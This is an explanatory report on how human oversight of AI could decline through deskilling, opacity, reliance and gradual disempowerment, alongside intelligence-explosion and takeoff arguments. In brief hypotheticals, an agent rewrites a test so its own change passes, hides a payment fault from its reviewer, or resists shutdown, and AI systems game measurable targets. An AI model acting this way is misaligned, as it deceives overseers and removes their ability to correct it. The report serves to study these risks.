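# Can AI erode human oversight without an intelligence explosion?

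## What is human oversight capacity, and how can it decline?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system, judging what it does, and correcting, overruling or stopping it. A radiologist exercises oversight by rereading a scan before accepting the diagnosis that software suggests, and a regulator does so by ordering a company to withdraw a product. Researchers studied similar activities for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Lawmakers now treat oversight as a safeguard in its own right, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

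Oversight matters in debates about AI catastrophe because people who lost it could no longer correct other failures. Many accounts of such a catastrophe depend on an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in ability as AI systems improve AI systems. The most sudden form is called "foom". "Takeoff" is the broader term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a gradual one would last years or decades. In fast-takeoff accounts, people lose control because they suddenly face AI far more capable than they are.

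People might also become unable to oversee near-human systems, even if those systems improve only step by step. Near-human systems are roughly as capable as skilled people at the work in question, better at some parts and worse at others. Gradual disempowerment is a similar but broader hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

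### The four parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the skill, information, time and power to act that people need for oversight to work. This list adapts *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which gives four conditions for a person's supervision to reduce risk. The person must have causal power over the system or its effects, and must know enough about the situation to see a risk and how to avert it ("epistemic access"). They must also have self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, and want to reduce the risk.

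To trace a decline, it helps to split knowledge into skill and information, since people can lose either while keeping the other. Judging a system's conduct requires both expertise and access to its records. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In its framework, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signals are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention then requires a person able to act and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. This framework builds on the earlier framework, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and both are conceptual frameworks rather than measurements.

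Suppose part of a software engineer's job at an online shop is to approve code changes from an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agent submits a change to how the shop retries failed card payments. The change passes every automated test, but it charges the customer twice when the bank's reply arrives late.

To catch this, the engineer must be able to see that a repeated payment request is dangerous and that the code doesn't guard against it. The engineer doesn't need to be able to write the whole program by hand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a developer overseeing AI can forget syntax but must still be able to reason about invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as one charge per order), how the program could fail, and what its design is for.

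The engineer also needs information, including the new code, the instruction the agent received, the list of tests that ran, and any record that the agent rewrote a test so that its own change would pass. The engineer needs enough time to use this information. Forty changes in an eight-hour day leave twelve minutes for each, before meetings or the engineer's other work, and that time helps only if the engineer is still concentrating by the thirtieth change. Finally, the engineer needs the power to reject a change, reverse it after release, and have the agent switched off if necessary.

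Oversight fails if any of these is seriously lacking. An engineer who understands the fault and has all the records and a free afternoon still can't prevent customers from being charged twice without the power to block the release. One with full authority but no understanding of payment systems will approve the change in good faith. Strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in another, since extra time lets a moderately skilled reviewer run experiments, and an expert needs less time. But modest weaknesses add up. If each part were adequate in 90 per cent of cases, and the failures were independent, all four would be adequate together in only about 66 per cent.

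The engineer is rarely the only safeguard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers monitor overall results and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. At the shop, a team that tracks complaints about double charges might find the fault a week after the engineer missed it, so a decline in one person's capacity does not mean that the organisation has lost oversight.

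### Formal and effective oversight

Oversight is formal when a procedure requires a person to sign off, and effective when that person could detect an error and act on it. An engineer's name on an approval shows that the procedure was followed, but it is little evidence that the oversight was effective.

Several research groups have described how someone can hold an oversight role without being able to oversee effectively. Sterz and colleagues do not count people as effective overseers if they can only observe, or if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing so. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found that two formally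 designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Lin and colleagues use the term "empty oversight" for a person who still approves outputs but no longer understands the task well enough to step in.

In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that taking away someone's power can also weaken their sense of understanding what is going on. The findings concern how people perceived their role, so they don't show how many errors an overseer in that position would miss.

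Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, spotting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement so well that the pair outperforms either alone. At the shop, a manager could test how well the engineer spots errors by planting known faults among the agent's changes and counting how many the engineer stops. A clean safety record would be much weaker evidence, because if the agent seldom makes mistakes, an engineer who approves changes without reading them will have much the same record as one who reads every line.

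Sterz and colleagues report that critics find it odd for organisations to appoint human experts to supervise AI that developers often build to outdo those same experts. Yet the evidence that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. In some studies, operators caught errors by automated systems. In one design, the machine offers a short list of answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one, and a person chooses whenever the list has more than one entry. This restriction made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Effective oversight of a capable system is therefore possible, at least when the work is designed to support it.

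### Absolute and relative decline

Oversight capacity can decline in two ways. In absolute decline, people become worse at overseeing even the same task. In relative decline, people are as able as before, but AI work becomes too hard, fast or plentiful for them to check.

Absolute and relative decline would produce different observations. Suppose the shop keeps a set of fifty old code changes, each with a known fault, and the engineer finds forty of the faults. If the engineer finds only thirty in an equally difficult set a year later, with the same tools and time, that is absolute decline. If the engineer still finds forty but catches a smaller share of the faults in the agent's current output, because the changes are longer and arrive more often, that is relative decline. The share of faults caught in daily work could fall in either case, so the shop needs the test results to distinguish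 them.

Testing the same people over time would also miss part of the problem. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, or never acquiring it because AI does the work that would have taught it. In the second case, no individual gets worse. For example, a firm's senior engineers may keep their judgement until they retire, while the juniors never develop it. Only comparing generations of staff at the same career stage would show the change.

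Deskilling weakens the first part of oversight capacity. Opacity reduces the supply of information, because people cannot tell what a system did or why. It can result from the system's workings, its speed and volume, or secrecy. Reliance means acting on an AI output without checking it independently, so people do not use the time and attention they have for oversight. This can be sensible when the stakes are low and the system is usually right. Automation bias is a more specific failing, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. An organisation or society is dependent on a system when it cannot stop using it without consequences it is unwilling to accept. Dependence removes the practical power to switch the system off, even if the formal right remains.

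Relative decline depends largely on how much expert time and delay are involved in verifying that an AI output is right. If the shop's agent starts submitting ten times as many changes and each takes as long to check as before, the shop needs ten times the expert hours or must check less thoroughly. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to reduce this time and delay by using AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge alone.

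### Active and passive loss of control

Discussions of AI risk more often use the phrase "loss of control" than "loss of oversight". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, applies it to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In what the report calls active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

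The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the passive kind more fully. People delegate important decisions to AI, and those decisions are then too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or nobody has an incentive to oversee them. Alternatively, people stop checking the systems because they trust them strongly and nothing obliges them to check. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. At the shop, a customer could be charged twice because an agent hid the payment fault from its reviewer, which would illustrate the active kind on a very small scale, or because an engineer approved the change without reading it, which would illustrate the passive kind.

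Passive loss of control has been studied much less. The 2025 edition acknowledged this, and Bengio and colleagues again devote their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios. In a separate chapter on human autonomy, they report the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that individual effects could accumulate until they changed whole societies. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for measuring the aggregate effects. The definition of loss of control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction but concentrates on unintended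 active loss.

That review also describes a scale that grades loss of control by how severe it is and how hard its consequences are to interrupt. A "deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, a "bounded" loss is severe but possible to interrupt, and a "strict" loss is severe and persistent. A double charge that the shop refunds the same day is at most a deviation. The worry about declining oversight concerns strict losses, where nobody notices the harm in time or can reverse it.

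A more radical definition comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. Being in control, on their view, takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and revise them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
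- "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the various parts of a system.

People lose control when any of these breaks down. Requisite variety corresponds closely to the distinction between absolute and relative decline. Deskilling causes absolute decline by shrinking people's capacity to respond, while a flood of AI output causes relative decline by increasing what they must respond to. Chin and colleagues give as examples of such a flood fake evidence overwhelming courts and fake submissions overwhelming research journals. People can lose control in either way without any AI system gaining it.

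Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that the potential for this already exists. This follows quite easily from their broad definition, which counts a service outage or a misleading chatbot as a possible route to lost control. Human oversight is narrower. People might keep a secure food supply, and so remain in control of something they care about, without being able to correct the AI systems that help deliver it. The framework is more useful here for showing that control is relative to who has it and at what level. An engineer can lose the ability to judge code while the company can still replace the AI agent, and the company can lose the ability to replace it while a government can still order the service to close.

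### The question

Could oversight capacity fall below what safe use of AI requires, with no runaway growth in AI ability?

A decline in oversight capacity can be harmless, so capacity must be compared with what safe use requires. The required level rises with the damage an error could do and the difficulty of undoing it, and it may fall as a system becomes more reliable. An engineer who has forgotten how to do something that no longer needs checking has lost a skill without weakening oversight. Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for each role, below which oversight is no longer meaningful. They expect oversight to fail abruptly once people drop below that level, because routine work hides the loss until something unusual happens. However, this abrupt failure is a hypothesis from a position paper.

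Ruling out an intelligence explosion still allows AI to improve and spread quickly. It excludes only explanations that require AI to quickly become far more capable than humans. If AI can erode oversight without an intelligence explosion, that doesn't make an explosion less likely, and both could happen together. Evidence at one scale also doesn't settle the question at another. Researchers can plant faults to test whether engineers have become worse reviewers, but whether the engineers' company could still manage without the AI agent depends on its staff, contracts and competitors. Tests of individual reviewers can't show whether a whole society could manage without AI.

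## Why do intelligence-explosion arguments expect control to be lost quickly?

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

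This argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and it gives no timetable. It also doesn't show that the gains stay large. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks how large successive gains would be. He calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gets by using its present ability to improve itself. He proposes that each side in the debate draw its expected returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could count against it. The evidence he suggests includes human evolution, the progress of chess programs, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors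 on a chip).

Yudkowsky also recalls questioning the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that showed cheap computers matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, on a steady trend. Yudkowsky doubted that a trend produced by human researchers would keep the same pace once far faster minds took over the research. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on those computers themselves. The next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

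### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter into a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

Suppose a system starts at human-level ability, set at 1, and a human team supplies one unit of effort a year against a recalcitrance of 10. The system gains 0.1 a year, so it reaches 2 after ten years and 3 after twenty. If the system instead does the research itself, so that the effort always equals its current ability, *I*, its progress depends on how recalcitrance (*R*) changes as it improves.

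| Recalcitrance as ability grows | Time from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*R* = 10/*I*) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| Stays the same (*R* = 10) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises in step (*R* = 10*I*) | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Rises faster (*R* = 10*I*²) | 15 years | 60 years | 240 years |

If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system further) falls, ability would exceed any finite level within ten years, absent physical limits. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If it rises in step with ability or faster, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress stalls, even though the system is still improving itself. An explosion therefore requires both self-improvement and remaining problems that don't get harder faster than the system gets better at solving them.

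Whether growth is steady or runaway doesn't determine how fast it is, and even steady growth can be very fast. If every recalcitrance in the table were a hundred times lower, the runaway case would finish in about five weeks. In the steady case, ability would double every 25 days and grow about a thousandfold in eight months.

Intelligence has no unit of measurement. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends Bostrom's use of a single number for it, describing the number as a toy model that his conclusions do not depend on. It also says that one ability, such as programming, could improve explosively while others lag far behind.

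Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The broader sense of "fast takeoff", which covers days to months, includes part of his moderate range. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, largely because he expects optimisation power to rise steeply. He expects a project to attract money and talent as it shows promise, and then to reach what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

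One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on this chapter, found the case for speed weak. Spare hardware and unread text could give an AI system a sudden boost, but only once, and developers may already have used them up. The argument therefore depends mostly on the growth in effort.

### The case against a sudden jump

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom" with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book. Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements, made in many places and then sold, copied or leaked, and a capable mind needs a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools that no single insight supplies. A team with one per cent of the world's AI researchers would have to be 99 times as productive per head as the others to match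 their combined output. Hanson still thought machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double in weeks or months, but with many participants growing together.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would probably be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI system that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is decent at it, and companies will already be using that one. Christiano expressed this as a prediction that the world economy will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now. Christiano called this "slow takeoff", but it would still be fast for a government living through it.

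Much of the disagreement is about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks a modest change in brains produced an enormous change in power, and that AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could arrive abruptly as a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step, and would notice and sell the intermediate versions. This is a reasonable answer, but it is weaker for abilities that developers don't measure.

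### What speed contributes

Speed matters in intelligence-explosion arguments because it leaves people no time to respond. In the fast takeoff that *Superintelligence* describes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a less extreme case, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years and people face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force. If a century of progress took five years, a law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive after more than sixty years' worth of change.

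Speed also makes warnings less useful. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, suggests that the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a rapidly improving system would spend very little time at the levels where people could recognise it as a serious competitor and still study its faults. People would struggle to learn even from a clear accident if a far more capable system replaced the faulty one a week later.

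Finally, a fast takeoff could give one system or project a decisive lead. Suppose the second-place developer is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts, and may then be strong enough to prevent any rival from catching up. If it lasts ten years, both go through almost all of it together, and each can check the other. Hanson's argument most directly challenges the claim that one project would gain a decisive lead. It gives less reason to think people would keep control, because many systems growing together could outpace regulators just as one could.

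In the fast account, the people in charge stay as skilled as they were at the start, and they lose control because the system's abilities outgrow theirs. This is the most extreme form of relative decline. Treating human ability as fixed is sensible over a few weeks, since an experienced engineer doesn't forget how payment systems work in that time.

The assumption is much less safe over decades. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give political processes excellent opportunities to adapt, with time to train new experts and try different approaches in turn. But if AI does the work that new experts would have learned from, society could end up with fewer experts despite the extra years. Christiano later described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how people might lose control without a sudden jump.

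### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is the time skilled professionals need to do it. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

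An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job, because the test's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the times were new to each problem. By May 2026 the agents had also become too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This tenfold yearly increase most resembles the constant row of the table above, though task length is not the same as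 intelligence. Runaway growth would make doubling times keep shrinking. METR's earlier figure was about four months, but the difference is small and the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so it is not much evidence of runaway growth.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released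 about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. By these measures, the best systems are still near-human at much professional work and already well ahead of most people at some of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most relevant measurement for the theory of an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this at one of the leading developers. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and analyzing internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

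METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, which grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

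METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

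The public, or even the developer, can recognise progress late even if it takes longer than a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

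### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (Adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's index to 1 gives about the same figure.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

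All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Keeping only the model runs that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. It has also revised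 its view of the pace both up and down this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. The forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but the exact year could easily change.

### Why acceleration is not yet an explosion

If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant, the next five years will bring ten years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year, so that it is 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times the old rate, the same five years will bring 62 years of progress. METR's comparison of one recent year with an earlier period is consistent with either future.

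People also still do much of the work. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress without AI's help would run at about 60 per cent of its present speed, so Anthropic does not seem to have reached Bostrom's crossover. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

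Automating part of research speeds it up less than it might seem to, because the tasks AI does poorly become the bottleneck. In July 2026 METR modelled what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for research at Anthropic. In one scenario consistent with that rise, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but researchers become only 2.75 times as productive because they still have to do everything else. That includes choosing which experiments to run, which takes a kind of judgement that models still lack to a large degree. The field as a whole would speed up by less than 2.75 times, since experiments also need computing power.

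A small experiment shows both the speed of improvement and its limits. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and people were still involved in the work.

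Still, the feedback loop that Good described has begun to operate, and even without an explosion it could leave less time for the gradual account to play out, since deskilling and the retirement of a generation of experts both take years. Suppose that going from near-human systems to far more capable ones would have taken ten years at the old pace. It would take five years if progress ran steadily at twice that pace, and two and a half if the pace doubled every year. A firm that stopped training junior engineers today would still employ most of its senior ones after two and a half years. People in that position would lose control largely as the fast account describes, because the systems were too far ahead of them and not because they had lost their skills.

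However, the near-human period might not end for every skill at once. AI could be far better than people at writing code while only matching them at deciding what the code should do, and people's skills could keep eroding wherever the two are still close. Relative decline also takes much less time than deskilling, since a company can multiply the amount of AI work awaiting review within months. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow the most advanced work. This would give institutions longer to prepare, but people would also work alongside near-human systems for longer and have more time to lose the skills that oversight requires.

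## How could control be lost if AI improves only gradually?

In accounts of gradual loss of control, AI works well enough that people keep giving it more to do. The accounts differ on what goes wrong. In some, people can no longer tell whether AI is doing what they want. In others, people lose the leverage that makes institutions serve them, or many small harms weaken society until a shock brings it down.

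People need skill, information and time to evaluate AI, and they need the power to act to influence it. Losing the ability to do either is enough to end oversight, as with the engineer at the online shop.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano, in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, finds solutions by trial and error on an enormous scale, so it should make persuasion easier much faster than it makes Bob wiser. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

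1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and badly for other goals.
2. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so organisations that pursue measurable goals gain resources and influence.
3. Measures eventually come apart from what people wanted them to stand for.
4. As the whole system grows more complex, people lose the ability to see the gap and repair it.
5. Measurable targets therefore come to determine where society goes, in place of human intentions.

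Suppose a city gives an AI system the target of reducing reported burglaries. The system tries thousands of changes and keeps those that lower the figure. Better street lighting might prevent burglaries, while a longer online form might only discourage victims from reporting them. Officials who see only the total can't tell which has happened. They could survey residents and add the results to the target, which would work until the system found changes that affected how residents answer. Christiano expects people to keep up with such repairs for a while, until the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning.

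This is a relative decline in oversight capacity. The officials are as competent as ever, but they lack the information to judge the system, and later they wouldn't understand it even if they had it. In the 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines AI systems trained to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes the most likely dangerous world as one where very few people understand the most important fields. That could happen because experts lose their skills, or because AI develops fields that no person ever learned.

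The claim that measurable goals are easier to pursue has some empirical support. METR's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks than on automatically scored ones is consistent with it, but concerns models rather than societies. In the discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a critic doubts that companies benefit from pursuing measurable goals, arguing for instance that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth. Christiano replies that long-term profit and survival are easy to measure too. This seems right, but it narrows the argument, because competition would then discourage companies from pursuing measures that mislead them, but not measures that harm other people.

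The same critic asks why reasoning should differ from muscle, since machines surpassed human strength centuries ago without taking over the future. Christiano answers that people can apply physical power to almost any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals, especially those that resemble its training targets, much better than others. No one knows how large that difference will be. Even if people find it hard to repair the measures, it is conjecture that they can never repair them.

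The essay describes how people could lose control before any AI system seizes it, but Christiano did not expect them to spend decades in that condition. In the comments, he expects potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before a "singularity", a period of explosive technological growth, and suggests that perhaps a year might separate people losing control from an outright takeover.

### Losing the leverage that comes from being needed

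*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about influence. It calls an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and distinguishes two sources of this alignment. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for human labour and thought. For example, a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, which limits what it can order even if the country holds no elections.

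They build their argument on six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through their choices, and implicitly, because the institutions rely on human work.
3. If institutions rely on people less, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
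4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in others worse.
6. If enough of them drift, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control if companies and governments just follow their ordinary incentives, even if no AI system seeks power. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand more control to AI. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make unnecessary. Human expertise could therefore start to shrink before AI is good enough to replace it.

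In discussing the state, they argue that citizens can question human officials and hold them to account, but that AI decisions might be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review might itself depend on more AI. Oversight boards could keep meeting but have little control over the systems that carry out policy.

Suppose an AI system decides two million benefit claims a year, and fifty officials each review eight of its decisions a day. Over 220 working days they would review 88,000 claims, or 4.4 per cent. If they choose the claims at random and can recognise mistakes, that is more than enough to estimate the system's error rate. But suppose AI also drafted the rules, which run to thousands of provisions that affect one another, and the officials need a second AI system to explain how the rules apply to each claim. Their estimate then depends on the second system's explanations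 being accurate.

Even perfect evaluation might not help. An auditor could prove that the system rejects valid claims and publish the finding, but a government that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to act on it than one that needs the claimants' taxes, work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI taxes to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens.

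Some of these claims rest on evidence. Institutions do rely on people at present, since workers receive about 60 per cent of US GDP, a share that has changed little in a century. The tobacco industry's long campaign to shape law and public attitudes is a case of economic power corrupting other institutions, although many governments eventually restricted tobacco. Rentier states give some support to the idea that governments respond less to people they don't need. But these states still employ human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

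The rest of the argument is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues write that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because "we have never seen its absence", and for the same reason nobody can yet check what its absence would do. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would show whether AI is displacing people, but not whether the displacement is permanent.

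The full argument also requires AI that competes successfully with people in almost every social role, from factory work to friendship. Near-human systems could meet that condition if they were cheap and available everywhere, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence. But AI that replaced people only in software and customer service would leave most implicit alignment in place, though it could still leave people unable to oversee software.

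### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt, overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. That event could be fairly modest, and a more resilient society would have survived it.

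Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe how a small failure might grow. The failure begins in one place, spreads to connected systems, and gets larger as those systems build on faulty results or feed their errors back to the source. If the whole network is already close to a critical threshold, the failure can push it abruptly into a different state.

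A thought experiment set in 2040 describes how society might reach that point. In it, fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer easily tell real documents from synthetic ones. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people change their behaviour even when nobody is looking. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to manage.

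Oversight is part of the resilience that wears away. Imagine an agency with enough staff to investigate ten serious AI incidents a month. If four happen in a normal month, it can absorb a shock that adds five more. If the normal number creeps up to nine, the agency still copes and its record still looks good, but the same shock now produces fourteen incidents and a backlog that grows by four a month. The agency has lost most of its spare capacity, even though its investigators' skills and its legal powers haven't changed. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, it would also be losing reliable information, because investigators rely on documents and recordings that have become easy to fake.

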